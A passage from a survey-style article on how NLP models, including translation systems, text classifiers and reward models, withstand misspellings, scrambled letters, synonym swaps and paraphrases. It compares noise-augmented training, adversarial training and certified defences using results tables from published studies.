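- **Natural errors** replace words with misspellings that people really made. The French ones came from corrections on Wikipedia and affected about 40% of the words.

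None of these procedures searches for a model's mistakes, so they are not strictly attacks, and the scores measure average quality rather than the worst case. The table gives the French results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training | Clean | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
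| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Middle scramble | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

Every swap is a possible middle scramble, and every middle scramble is a possible full scramble. Training on the larger set should therefore protect against the smaller one, and it did. The model trained on full scrambles scored 39.5 BLEU on swaps, while the model trained on swaps scored 2.7 on full scrambles. With BLEU in place of success rates, the transfer ratio from swaps to full scrambles is (2.7 − 1.7) ÷ (39.7 − 1.7), or about 0.03.

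Sampling alone would not have produced the first of these results. A word of seven different letters has 5,040 possible orders, and only four of them are swaps of the permitted kind, so the model trained on full scrambles can hardly have seen any swapped words of that length. It must have learned a general tolerance of reordering that extended to the parts of A that training almost never sampled.

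Swap training also did better on middle scrambles than the small size of the set would suggest, with a transfer ratio of 0.74. Swaps and middle scrambles overlap heavily for short words. A four-letter word has only two middle letters, so its only middle scramble is a swap. Full scrambling also moves the first and last letters and alters words of two and three letters, which neither swaps nor middle scrambles do. This is probably why the score of the model trained on middle scrambles dropped from 42.2 to 3.4 when it was tested on full scrambles.

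A keyboard typo introduces a new letter, which reordering cannot do, so on this view training on one should not help with the other. Keyboard training did leave the score on swaps almost unchanged, at 10.6 compared with 10.5 without it. But training on full scrambles lowered the keyboard score to 3.1, compared with 8.3 for the model trained on clean text. The keyboard score also fell in German (from 6.4 to 3.0) and Czech (from 7.1 to 3.7).

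Too little coverage can explain why a model gains nothing, but not why it gets worse. A likely reason is that a model trained on scrambles stops using letter order and relies only on which letters a word contains, so one wrong letter does more harm. Consistent with this, a model that Belinkov and Bisk built to ignore letter order scored only 4.3 on keyboard typos after training on clean French.

### Mixing the kinds

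If narrow coverage is the problem, training on more kinds of error should solve it, at least for the kinds added. Belinkov and Bisk tested this by choosing one kind at random for each training sentence. The last column is the average over clean text and all five kinds of error.

| Training | Clean | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
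| Full scramble + keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 | 35.5 |
| Full scramble + natural | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 6.7 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Keyboard + natural | 38.5 | 17.3 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 35.7 |

The model trained on all three kinds handled every kind. It scored 3 to 4 points lower on each than the model trained on that kind alone, and 5.6 points lower on clean text than the model trained on clean text. Its average is only slightly higher than that of the model trained on the mixture without natural errors, but the average counts scrambling three times. Over full scrambles, keyboard typos and natural errors alone, the model trained on all three averages 34.6 and the other averages 32.0.

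Models trained on two of the three kinds of error were tested on the kind left out. They scored 6.7 on keyboard typos, 1.5 on full scrambles and 18.7 on natural errors, compared with 8.3, 1.7 and 17.4 for a model trained on clean text. Adding a second kind of error to the training therefore did almost nothing for a third, which is the best evidence in these experiments for the coverage view.

The mixture of scrambles and keyboard typos also shows that the two kinds don't conflict. Training on scrambles alone had made keyboard typos more harmful, but the model trained on both came within a point, on each kind, of the model trained only on that kind. The harm came from what the model happened to learn when it saw only scrambles.

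The 36.0 for training on natural errors is probably a little high. The training and test errors came from the same list, which averages 2.7 misspellings for each French word it covers, so the model had already seen some of the test misspellings.

### Why another mixture helped with natural errors

Two years later, a different mixture of artificial errors gave a much better result. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, used random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps of letters. They left 60% of the words clean, applied each kind of error to 10%, and drew new errors on every pass through the data. The test used natural errors from the same sources as before, and the model saw none of them in training. The table gives BLEU scores when every word that had an error in the list was misspelled.

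| Source language | Natural errors, clean training | Natural errors, mixed training | Clean text, clean training | Clean text, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12.5 | 23.3 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| French | 11.5 | 19.4 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Czech | 16.6 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 27.1 |

The mixture recovered half the points lost to natural errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, while scores on clean text barely fell. Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of scrambles and keyboard typos had added only 1.6 points in German and 1.3 in French.

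Karpukhin and colleagues then trained German models on one kind of error, and on all but one.

| Kind of error | BLEU with only this kind | BLEU with all but this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Without deletions, the gain over clean training fell from 10.9 points to 2.5, close to Belinkov and Bisk's result. Their mixtures contained no deletions or insertions. Yet when they examined about 40 of the natural German errors by hand, 32% were omitted letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". Another 34% were phonetic, and some of these also drop a letter, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". Deletions therefore overlap with a large part of the natural errors, while scrambles and keyboard typos overlap with very little of them.

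The two experiments also differ in other ways. Belinkov and Bisk used an older type of network, changed every word they could, and generated the errors only once. Karpukhin and colleagues say that the right amount of noise matters as well as the right kind. But when they removed deletions from the noise and kept their own network and method, they lost most of the gain, so the missing kinds of noise probably account for much of the disagreement.

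Overlap doesn't explain all the results in the table. Training on substitutions alone slightly lowered the score, yet leaving them out of the full mixture also lowered it, by 3.1 points. Insertions are uncommon among the natural errors, but removing them lowered the score by 4.5 points. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which forces the network to tolerate letters in unexpected places. If so, the network learned something more general from the mixture than how to handle the four operations. The full mixture also contained four times as many errors as the training on a single kind, so part of its advantage could come from the number of errors.

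*Word Shape Matters* (Wang, Zhang and Xing, 2020) repeated the one-kind experiment in French and got a different result. Training on swaps alone raised the score on natural errors from 28.9 to 50.2, slightly more than training on all four kinds (48.7). Training on deletions alone helped least, raising the score to 38.3, but that model also lost nearly nine points on clean text, so its training may have gone badly. The success of swaps is harder to reconcile with the German results, especially because Karpukhin and colleagues report the same trend in French as in German.

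The same experiments suggest that an invariance set is limited by the amount of noise in training as well as the kind. At the noise rate used in training, a model trained on insertions matched the ordinary model on artificial errors (51.7 against 51.5). When the rate doubled, it fell well behind (39.7 against 46.4). Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the noise pattern they were trained on. But that doesn't fit the result for the model trained on all four kinds, which was already behind the ordinary model at the training rate, where its coverage should have helped most.

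Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture also stopped helping when they moved from misspellings to posts on Reddit. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 on French posts and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 on English ones. Such posts differ from edited text mainly in new words, grammar, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", and a few random letter changes would not produce any of these.

### Kinds of change that nobody can list

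The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of change, but no complete list of them exists. *perturber* (2026), a service that alters texts for robustness tests, catalogues 68 changes in 11 families and gives researchers common definitions, so that two studies of the same change test the same thing. But those 68 changes can combine in 2,278 pairs, and the catalogue cannot cover every way people will rephrase a sentence. Training on fixed lists of synonyms has the same problem on a smaller scale.

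This objection limits the remedy more than it weakens the explanation. Even if nobody can train on every kind of change, models may still fail because training covered too few. Broad robustness therefore has to come partly from generalisation. Training on full scrambling also worked on swaps, which shows that a well-chosen kind of change can stand in for many others.

### Whether one model can resist several kinds

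A more basic worry is that protection against one kind of change might rule out protection against another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that this can happen with numerical inputs. Their experiments used images.

The proof uses a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature, x₀, equals the label with a fixed probability of at least a half. Each of d other features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Each of these weak features alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum can be very reliable.

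With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100 when the label is +1, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

- **Dense noise** can move every feature by up to 2η = 0.04. This is enough to shift the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, but x₀ hardly changes.
- **Sparse noise** can move the features by a total of 2. This is enough to flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but the sum changes by 2 at most.

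A model that relies on x₀ resists dense noise but fails under sparse noise, and a model that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average below a 50% error rate across the two kinds of noise, the rate a model gets by always giving the same answer. They call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

The trade-off was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever kind of noise did the most damage to each image. The table shows accuracy (%) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The target is the lower of the accuracies reached by two networks, each trained and tested on a single kind of noise. A single network could match it if there were no trade-off.

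| Images | Kinds of change | Target | Trained on both, worse kind for each image | Trained on both, blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Dense and sparse noise | 66.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Dense noise and rotation | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST | Dense noise and rotation | 91.4 | 83.8 | 62.6 |

Networks trained on both kinds scored 5 to 8 points below the target, but far above those trained on one. A CIFAR10 network trained only on dense noise got 16.4% right when the attacker could also choose sparse noise. The worst case was MNIST digits with three kinds of noise, where accuracy against all three was only about 50%. This was partly because training had made the network's gradients less useful to the training attack without making the network robust.

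The last column of the table matters most for the coverage view. There the attacker applies weaker versions of both changes at once, such as a small rotation with a little noise. Networks that had trained on both kinds separately lost up to 21 more points. A set that contains all rotations and all noisy images still leaves out images that are both. In the same way, training on typos and on paraphrases may not cover a paraphrase with typos.

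A result on rotated CIFAR10 images also bears on the artefact view. These images have black edges that are easy to spot, and a network could have reached the best possible average by using them to decide which specialist's solution to apply. Tramèr and Boneh found that training on both kinds of change did not produce such a network, so the trained network apparently made little use of the edges.

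### Search systems and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* contains a similar comparison for text. It covers five kinds of training, and a combination of four of them, for two types of search model and a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The attacks on the reward model try either to make a worse answer outscore a better one, using up to 512 edits, or to raise an answer's score by inserting an irrelevant sentence. The table gives the success rates (%) of these attacks. Random edits change letters and words, and gradient-guided swaps use the model's gradients to choose replacements.

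| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Shifted word vectors | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
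| All except paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The transfer ratio is 0.75 from gradient-guided swaps to random edits and 0.27 in the other direction. Training on any of the edits gave little protection against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences gave this model some protection against random edits (a ratio of 0.32), which a strict version of the coverage view would not predict. But for the reranker, a model that reorders search results, training on inserted sentences made random edits slightly more successful, and training on random edits did the same for inserted sentences.

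None of the training used swaps chosen by a masked language model, so these swaps test robustness to an unseen attack. After the combined training, which was the broadest, they still succeeded in 97.0% of attempts, but the average number of edits rose from 48.6 to 83.1. The combined training was also sometimes less effective than training on a single kind of change. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded in 94.5% of attempts against the reranker with combined training and 88.3% against the one trained only on those swaps. On the reward model, the combined training worked better than the single-kind training, so there is no consistent trade-off of the kind found in images.

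### Paraphrases as a stand-in for other changes

The most direct recent challenge to the coverage view comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. They argue that nobody can list every way in which a reward model's input might change, so they trained on paraphrases alone. Their training minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here r is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, s is the correct score, and ỹ is an automatic paraphrase of the answer. The second term penalises any difference between the scores of the two wordings. The tests covered 28 changes, most of them nothing like a paraphrase, such as typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code.

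| Task | Accuracy lost to other changes, ordinary | Accuracy lost to other changes, paraphrase-trained | Accuracy on changed texts, ordinary | Accuracy on changed texts, paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 8.3 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 17.1 | 8.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 9.1 | 5.8 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 16.6 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The losses from changes other than paraphrase fell by about half on the two chat tasks. Part of that improvement comes from a lower starting point, because the paraphrase-trained model was 2 to 6 points less accurate on the original texts. Its accuracy on changed texts fell on safety but rose by 3 to 4 points on three tasks, which is a smaller gain but still real transfer to changes that the training did not cover.

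Oddly, on some tasks, training on paraphrases helped less with paraphrases than with other changes. On hard chat, the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 points to 6.4, and on reasoning it grew slightly. The penalty may have made the scores less sensitive to changes in general, without teaching the model much about paraphrases in particular.

Paraphrase training with a very similar penalty barely helped in the comparison of search and reward models above. Different tests probably explain much of the difference in results. Wu and colleagues applied a fixed set of changes without regard to the model, while the other comparison used a search to find edits that would fool it. A general loss of sensitivity can be enough to handle fixed changes but far too little to withstand edits chosen to fool the model.

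Other recent work on large models leaves the question open because it tested them only on the kinds of noise used in training. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on instructions with six kinds of noise, including misspelled, deleted and shuffled words. The gains were small and uneven. With every test instruction altered, the largest Llama model scored 72.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on noisy instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones.

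Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, came closer to a transfer test. They made nine kinds of change to the letters, words or sentences in instructions for models that write code, and trained 198 versions of six base models. But they tested each model trained on a single kind of change only on changes at the same level (letter, word or sentence), so a model trained on typos was never tested on synonyms or rephrased sentences.

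## Defences built on a fixed list of synonyms

Some defences use a fixed list of allowed word swaps and train a model to keep its answer under any combination of them. A few can prove that no combination will change the answer for a given text, but the proof does not cover swaps outside the list. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave attackers and defenders different lists. Three list-based defences then kept only 25% to 65% of the accuracy they had gained when both sides used the same list. A method with no list did better than all three against two of the three attacks.

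### Boxing in the synonyms

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed each word up to eight substitutes, taken from a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. Even with that limit, the median IMDB review has 10^31 possible rewordings, far too many to check one by one. The paper used interval bound propagation to check them all at once.

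1. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value of every coordinate among the vectors of the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. It passes the box through the network layer by layer, working out the lowest and highest value that each unit could produce.
3. If the correct label wins even in the worst case, no combination of listed swaps can change the answer. The text then has a certificate.

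For a unit that computes z = a·x + b from inputs between l and u, the output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = ½ a·(l + u) + b and r = ½ |a|·(u − l)

Suppose the list for "delights" in the running example contains "joys" and "pleasures", each vector has two coordinates, and the unit computes z = 2x₁ − x₂.

| Word | Vector | z |
|---|---|---|
| delights | (3, 1) | 5 |
| joys | (2, 0) | 4 |
| pleasures | (4, 3) | 5 |

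The box runs from l = (2, 0) to u = (4, 3), so μ = ½(2×6 − 3) = 4.5 and r = ½(2×2 + 3) = 3.5, which puts z between 1 and 8. If a positive z means a favourable review, none of the listed synonyms can change the answer. The bound is much wider than the true range of 4 to 5 because the box has corners where no word lies, such as (2, 3). With b = −2, the three words would still score 2 or 3, but the bound would run from −1 to 6 and the proof would fail.

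This slack can build up from layer to layer, so ordinary networks almost never earn certificates. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to minimise

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U

L is the ordinary loss, U is the upper bound on the loss over the whole box, and κ sets the balance between them. The boxes started small and grew during training. The network also rearranged the word vectors so that synonyms fitted tightly into a box. Without that step, no convolutional network was certified robust on more than 52.2% of the development texts.

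The table compares this training with ordinary training and with adding four randomly reworded copies of each text. The genetic attack searches the same synonym list that the certificate covers, so the true accuracy against the worst listed rewording lies between the percentages in the last two columns.

| Data and model | Training | Under genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
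| IMDB, convolutional network | Random rewordings | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Random rewordings | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Interval bounds | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The certified model was provably right on 74.2% of IMDB reviews, whatever combination of listed words an attacker chose. Its accuracy on clean text fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and by four points on SNLI. The networks were also small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result, because the intervals grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

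### Words outside the list

A certificate covers only words whose vectors fall inside the box, whether or not they are synonyms. Suppose an attacker replaces "delights" with "thrills", which is not on the list and has the vector (1, 4). Then z = −2 and the model classifies the review as negative. The certificate is still true, because the vector for "thrills" is outside the box.

A longer list would cover more attacks, but a chain of near-synonyms can connect words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues considered treating neighbouring words as identical, along with their neighbours' neighbours and so on. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 would have fallen into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A model that gave all of these the same meaning could not tell whether a review was positive or negative. Newer certificates still require a limit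 on which words count as synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026) defines its guarantee over each word's k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance.

### Mixing synonyms and polling altered copies

Region-based training replaces the box with a tighter shape. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced DNE, which swaps each word's vector for a random weighted average of the vectors of the word and its synonyms. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the possible averages form the convex hull of those vectors. In the example above, z stays between 4 and 5 everywhere in the hull, the same range as for the words themselves.

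Propagating a convex hull through a deep network is hard, so DNE only samples points from the hull and uses gradients to find damaging ones. This gives up the proof of robustness but makes the method practical for BERT. During training, the hull also includes synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights. At test time, DNE averages the model's predictions over several randomly mixed copies of the text. ASCC, a method from 2021, also trains on the convex hull.

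Randomised smoothing recovers a guarantee by taking the model's majority label over many altered copies of a text. SAFER makes the copies by randomly swapping words for listed synonyms. A text and its reworded version produce many of the same copies, so a large enough majority for one label will survive any listed swap. The method needs no knowledge of the network's structure and, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes, avoids the trouble that interval bounds have with models that split words into pieces. However, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness, because its chains of synonyms connected unrelated words.

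RanMASK needs no synonym list. It hides random words in many copies of a text, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. Suppose it hides 36 of the 40 words in a text and an attacker changes two. Both changed words are hidden in (36/40) × (35/39), or about 81%, of the possible copies, and those copies are identical to copies of the original. The attack can therefore change at most 19% of the votes, so a label that started with more than 69% keeps its majority. The guarantee limits how many words the attacker can change but allows any replacements.

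### Eleven defences without the attacker's list

Papers on list-based defences had usually let the defender train on the attacker's synonyms. Li and colleagues objected that no defender can control which words an attacker uses. They drew the attackers' synonyms from word vectors adjusted to bring out synonymy, and the defenders' synonyms from ordinary word vectors. They trained BERT with eleven defences on AG News, a collection of news items sorted into four topics, and attacked 1,000 test items. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words and try up to 50 substitutes for each. The table gives accuracy (%).

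| Defence | Approach | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain BERT | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Data augmentation | Attacked examples | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| MixADA | Blends with attacked examples | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| PGD-K | Shifted vectors | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | Shifted vectors | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
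| TA-VAT | Shifted vectors | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| InfoBERT | Mutual information | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| DNE | Synonym list | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| ASCC | Synonym list | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| SAFER | Synonym list | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | Hidden words | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| FreeLB++ | Shifted vectors, wider search | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |

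Li and colleagues also ran the three list-based defences with the attacker's list. The last column shows how much of the gain over plain BERT remained when the defender had to use its own list.

| Defence | Attack | With attacker's list | With own list | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | TextFooler | 46.6 | 31.8 | 46% |
| SAFER | TextBugger | 55.4 | 41.2 | 55% |
| DNE | TextFooler | 44.9 | 28.7 | 37% |
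| DNE | TextBugger | 42.2 | 28.2 | 25% |
| ASCC | TextFooler | 39.0 | 28.2 | 46% |
| ASCC | TextBugger | 44.2 | 37.0 | 65% |

These shares are in effect transfer ratios from one list to another, calculated from accuracy instead of success rates. They would probably be lower if the lists overlapped less. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, which contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words.

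All three defences also helped against BERT-Attack, which has no fixed list, by between 5.5 and 15.2 points. Some of that protection may come from averaging over copies, which DNE and SAFER both do. How a defence combines the results from the copies can matter more than its training. Under TextFooler, SAFER kept 31.8% accuracy when it averaged the model's scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. Switching from averaging to voting also raised RanMASK's accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6% with only 5% of the words hidden. Li and colleagues explain that vote counts barely move when one word changes, so TextFooler cannot use them to identify which swaps are working. They therefore used averaged scores in the main comparison.

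Convex-hull defences did worse in a later test. On IMDB, Li and colleagues found that DNE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 28.0%. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, used the same dataset, Li and colleagues' software and similar limits on the attack, but found that DNE lowered accuracy from 30.7% to 14.9% and ASCC lowered it to 22.2%. BERT's accuracy under attack without a defence was three times as high in the second test, so the set-ups must have differed in some important way.

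### Whether the augmentation gains are transfer

Adding attacked examples to the training data raised accuracy on AG News by 19.5, 19.8 and 15.7 points against the three attacks. Li and colleagues do not name the attack that produced the examples, and say only that the defender must know it beforehand. It is therefore unclear whether these similar gains show strong transfer.

They report a single clean accuracy for this defence, which suggests that one model faced all three attacks. At least two of the gains are transfer if its examples came from one attack, but none is if they came from all three. Either way, the table has no separate model trained on each attack, so it can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio. The gains also varied much more on IMDB, at 8.7, 10.8 and 1.6 points, with the smallest against BERT-Attack.

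Zhu and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their statement that augmentation works only against the attack that generated the examples. On SST-2, augmentation raised accuracy by 13.9 points under TextFooler, 7.5 under PSO, 4.0 under a genetic attack, 3.5 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BAE. If one attack supplied the examples, at least four of these gains reflect transfer to other attacks, though most of them are small.

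### A wider search with no list

In the same paper, Li and colleagues proposed FreeLB++, which removes FreeLB's limit on how far the word vectors may shift and takes more steps to search for a damaging shift. It doesn't rely on predicting the attacker's synonyms. With steps of size α, the shift after t steps is at most t·α, so the number of steps determines the maximum shift. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps and then fell, possibly because the shifted texts no longer resembled the originals.

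On AG News, raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 increased FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% and PGD-K's from 21.8% to 45.2%. The two methods were then almost level, so PGD-K's low accuracy in the main table is mostly due to its small region. *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which has several of the same authors, reports similar accuracies of 47.6% for FreeLB++ and 50.0% for PGD.

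This supports the idea that coverage matters, and a large region in every direction covered the attackers' synonyms better than a partly wrong list. But the wider region did not help everywhere. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB, and RanMASK beat both.

The gains also depended on limiting the attacker. On IMDB, where the benchmark let attacks change only 10% of the words, Xu and colleagues found that FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 26.9% to 48.2%. Without the benchmark's limits, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.8%. This may partly explain why Altinisik and colleagues, who also shifted word vectors, found that PGD-AT made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler on IMDB.

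### The benchmark in 2025

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the comparison to six datasets, including ones for paraphrase detection and commonsense questions. They left out DNE and ASCC because both need a synonym list prepared in advance. Their comparison also doesn't include SAFER, RanMASK, data augmentation or FreeLB++, so most of the 2021 ranking remains untested. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) under TextFooler on two sets of film reviews, on MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and on SciTail (whether one sentence supports another).

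| Training | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.59 | 3.94 | 2.32 | 44.45 |
| PGD | 8.73 | 12.85 | 9.86 | 50.19 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 6.66 | 11.48 | 47.04 |
| TA-VAT | 10.71 | 8.26 | 8.70 | 52.21 |
| TTSO++ | 43.27 | 38.09 | 42.49 | 54.47 |

Wang and Lin retested part of the ranking, and it did not hold. FreeLB had beaten PGD-K on AG News under all three attacks, but in their tests it did worse than PGD on three of the four datasets. With RoBERTa on MR, both did slightly worse than ordinary training. Wang and Lin used five search steps, compared with 30 for FreeLB++ on AG News, so their results provide little evidence about the wider search.

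The new best performer, TTSO++, is Wang and Lin's own variant of a method that, during training, divides the model's raw outputs by a "temperature" of about 10 before converting them into probabilities. It needs no synonyms and adds about 10% to the training time, whereas PGD took four to ten times as long as ordinary training. Wang and Lin attribute its success to reducing the model's overconfidence.

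The gain could also come from the size of the model's raw outputs, which tend to be much larger after this kind of training. If an attack uses them without the division, almost every probability will be close to 0 or 1, and the attack will lose the signal that guides its search, as it does with vote counting. Testing the model with an attack that rescales the outputs first would show how much of the gain is real.

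### Certificates for insertion, deletion and reordering

Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions as an open problem, and later certificates have covered them. *Text-CRS* (2023) offers guarantees for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. *CERT-ED* (2024) covers adding, deleting and substituting words with a single guarantee based on edit distance, the smallest number of such changes that turns one text into another. It polls the model on copies of the text with random words deleted. If an attacker inserts a word, many of the copies will lack it and look like copies of the original. CERT-ED beat RanMASK on four of five datasets in both accuracy and the number of altered texts its certificates covered.

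*AdaptDel* (2025) develops this approach with a deletion rate that can vary. Its guarantee has the form

f(x̄) = f(x) for every text x̄ within r edits of x

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes another method, LipsLev, which builds convolutional classifiers whose outputs can change only by a limited amount per character edit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) derives tighter guarantees for attackers limited to one type of edit, such as insertion.

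These certificates remove the dependence on a synonym list, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, it takes six word edits to turn "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "What this film offers is delights and surprises, and many of them", but only one to change "many" to "few". A certificate wide enough to cover the paraphrase would therefore also require the model to classify "This film offers few delights and surprises" as a positive review.

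## The view that the models themselves were the limit

Weak transfer may have had less to do with the training examples than with the networks. A network's design might rule out the right behaviour whatever the data, or it might allow that behaviour but training might produce something narrower. The network might also be too small, or have learned from too little text before its training on the task. For changes to letters, there is good evidence that design was not the obstacle, and some recent results suggest that better training methods could make the same network more robust with the same data. Some kinds of protection transfer further in larger models than in small ones, but no size tested so far has removed the problem.

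### A network that ignores letter order by design

Alongside charCNN, Belinkov and Bisk built a translation model called meanChar, which represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors. For a word with letters c₁ to c_n, the word's vector is

w = (e(c₁) + … + e(c_n)) ÷ n

meanChar represents a word by summing the vectors of its letters. Their order doesn't affect the sum, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same vector. After training on clean French, meanChar scored 34.3 BLEU on scrambled text, the same as on clean text. charCNN, trained the same way, failed almost completely on fully scrambled text.

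The meanChar design solves only one problem. The keyboard typo "noide" moves the vector for "noise" by (e(d) − e(s)) ÷ 5. Typos of this kind cut meanChar's score to 4.3, and natural misspellings cut it to 12.6. charCNN scored higher on both.

Ignoring letter order also lowered meanChar's scores on clean text, by about 8 BLEU in French and 7 in German compared with charCNN. One likely reason is that an average cannot distinguish anagrams such as "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel). On clean Czech, meanChar scored only 3.7 against charCNN's 26.0, possibly because Czech words change form so much.

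Nor was the built-in invariance necessary. After training on all three kinds of error, charCNN did better than meanChar even on full scrambles.

### How charCNN learned several invariances

charCNN scans each word with 1,000 filters, each of which combines six neighbouring letters at a time. If a filter gives all six positions the same weight, it simply adds up the letters and ignores their order, much as meanChar does. Belinkov and Bisk therefore measured how much the weights varied across the six positions. They averaged the result over all the filters, separately for each of the 25 numbers in a letter's vector.

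The weights varied least in the model trained on full scrambles, which had come close to reproducing meanChar. They varied much more in the models trained on keyboard typos or natural errors, where particular letter sequences still carry information. The model trained on all three kinds of error fell in between. The same design can thus become almost insensitive to letter order or remain sensitive to it, depending on the training data.

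Belinkov and Bisk suggest that different filters in the mixed model specialise in different kinds of error. Their averages across filters can't confirm this, because an intermediate value could mean that some filters ignore order and others don't, or that every filter partly ignores it. For the suggestion to hold, the weights of individual filters would have to fall into distinct groups.

### Misspellings and word pieces

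Ordinary designs can also handle synonym swaps. If a network gives both words in a listed swap the same vector, the swap doesn't change its output, although Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge "good" with "bad". Misspellings are harder to handle because most language models have no vector for a misspelled word.

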